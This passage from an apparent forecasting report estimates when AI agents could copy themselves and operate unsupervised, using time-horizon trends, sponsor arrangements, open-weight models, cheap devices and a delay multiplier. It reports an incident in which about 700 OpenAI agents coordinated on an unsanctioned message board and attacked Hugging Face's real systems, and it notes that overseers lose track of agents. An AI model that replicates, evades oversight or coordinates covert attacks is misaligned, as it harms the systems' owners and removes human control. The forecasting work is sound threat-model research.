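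People may help agents replicate. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide an agent's earnings. Each copy could keep everything it earns, all copies could share a wallet with their developer, or each copy could keep what it needs and pass part of the surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who stands to profit has a reason to pass the identity checks and cover early losses. The H100 in the example, at $274 a week, would cost about $14,000 a year.

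People can also help agents unintentionally. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge of them check their work less carefully and lose track of what the agents have done.

Human help makes it less clear what event is being forecast. Suppose a developer opens an account for an agent, funds it for a month and then stops helping. If the agent survives, it meets Qu and colleagues' definition of a self-sovereign agent, which rules out only ongoing human participation. It would not meet a definition that requires an agent to get all its resources by itself. The forecast should therefore state what help a person may give an agent before it has to operate alone.

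An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, which saves the time it would take to get past a developer's security. But open-weight models lag closed ones by an estimated eight months. If horizons double every four months, that is two doublings, so a forecast for open-weight models should start from a horizon a quarter as long.

Running small models on cheap devices costs an agent almost nothing, since the devices' owners pay for the electricity. But the models are very slow. The 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment would need a month to write a million tokens, which might be enough to keep a foothold but hardly enough to run a business.

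A better agent program could raise performance without any change to the model. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to get good results, and much less on the other models, so they regard their results as a reasonable lower bound. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the difference between METR's program and OpenAI's was at least 1.4 doublings, or nearly six months of progress at four months per doubling. A program that improved on METR's by that much would bring the forecast date forward by nearly six months, although METR thought such changes unlikely to alter its conclusions.

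Agents can also work together, which a horizon measured on one agent doesn't capture. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's real systems, after reaching milestones together that none could have reached alone. This was not replication, because the number of agents grew when OpenAI's evaluation launched more batches and fell when their runs ended.

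### Whether the gap is closing

Some evidence suggests that benchmark results carry over better to real work as models improve. Kwa and colleagues compared models' horizons on METR's tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, which uses faults from real open-source projects. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on the real faults. The ratio was 1.7 for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for o1, whose horizon was slightly longer on the real faults.

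Part of this narrowing comes from low time estimates for the easiest faults, which also made the SWE-bench trend too steep. Kwa and colleagues estimated that those faults took an average of 3.9 minutes, based on the benchmark's own estimates, but METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried. SWE-bench Verified also has no opponents and marks answers automatically, so it covers only some of the differences that matter for replication. Naam's figures from OpenAI's internal tasks suggest that the gap has recently been growing.

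Defenders also gain from better models. A hosting company can use them to look for weaknesses in its systems and review suspicious accounts, but this help has limits. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had so many long transcripts to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

If defences keep improving, the required horizon rises too. Suppose agents' horizons double every four months and the required horizon doubles every year. The gap then closes by two doublings a year instead of three, as if agents' doubling time were six months and the requirement were fixed. Starting from 16 hours, agents would take about 20 months to catch up with a requirement that is now 167 hours, compared with 13.5 months if the requirement stayed the same.

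The balance between attackers and defenders probably depends on where the agent runs. Large cloud companies have staff, data and good models, and they can change their checks quickly. Nobody is likely to do the same for an old TV box, so better models should help attackers more there.

### A multiplier for real conditions

A forecaster can combine these differences into one number, m, and multiply the required horizon by it. This moves the date by

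delay = doubling time × log2(m)

If m is less than 1, the delay is negative and the date comes earlier. A factor of ten adds 3.3 doublings.

| Multiplier | Doublings added | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | −1 | −3 months | −4 months | −7 months |
| 2 | 1 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 7 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |

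With a doubling time of four months, the projection that starts from 16 hours in mid-April 2026 reaches 167 hours at the end of May 2027. A multiplier of ½ moves that date to the end of January 2027, and a multiplier of 10 moves it to July 2028. Unless the forecaster has a good reason to prefer one value, the forecast should cover the whole range.

The right range for the multiplier depends on the event. For assisted copying, a multiplier of 1 is reasonable. For self-sustaining operation with some human help, a reasonable range is ½ to 10. The low end allows for a sponsor who removes the hardest steps, and the high end allows for a market that the agent handles badly. For rogue replication, values below 1 are hard to justify, because the messiness penalty implies a factor of about 11 for a task with a messiness score of 8, and rogue replication would probably score higher. These ranges are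 judgements, since nobody has measured the multiplier for any replication event.

METR already allowed for opponents and for the gap between benchmarks and practice when it judged that a 20-hour horizon would be too short for rogue replication, so applying the multiplier to that figure would count those difficulties twice. The multiplier should be applied to an estimate based on the length of the work, such as the illustrative 40-hour job. If that estimate uses a newcomer's time instead of an expert's, it already includes unfamiliarity, so the multiplier should leave it out.

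A forecaster who uses a multiplier also assumes that a long enough horizon would overcome every obstacle. Some obstacles may not depend on the horizon, such as a rule that every cloud company must verify its customers in person. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of such a barrier should assign 20% to the outcome that longer horizons alone never lead to replication, and spread the remaining 80% over the projected dates.
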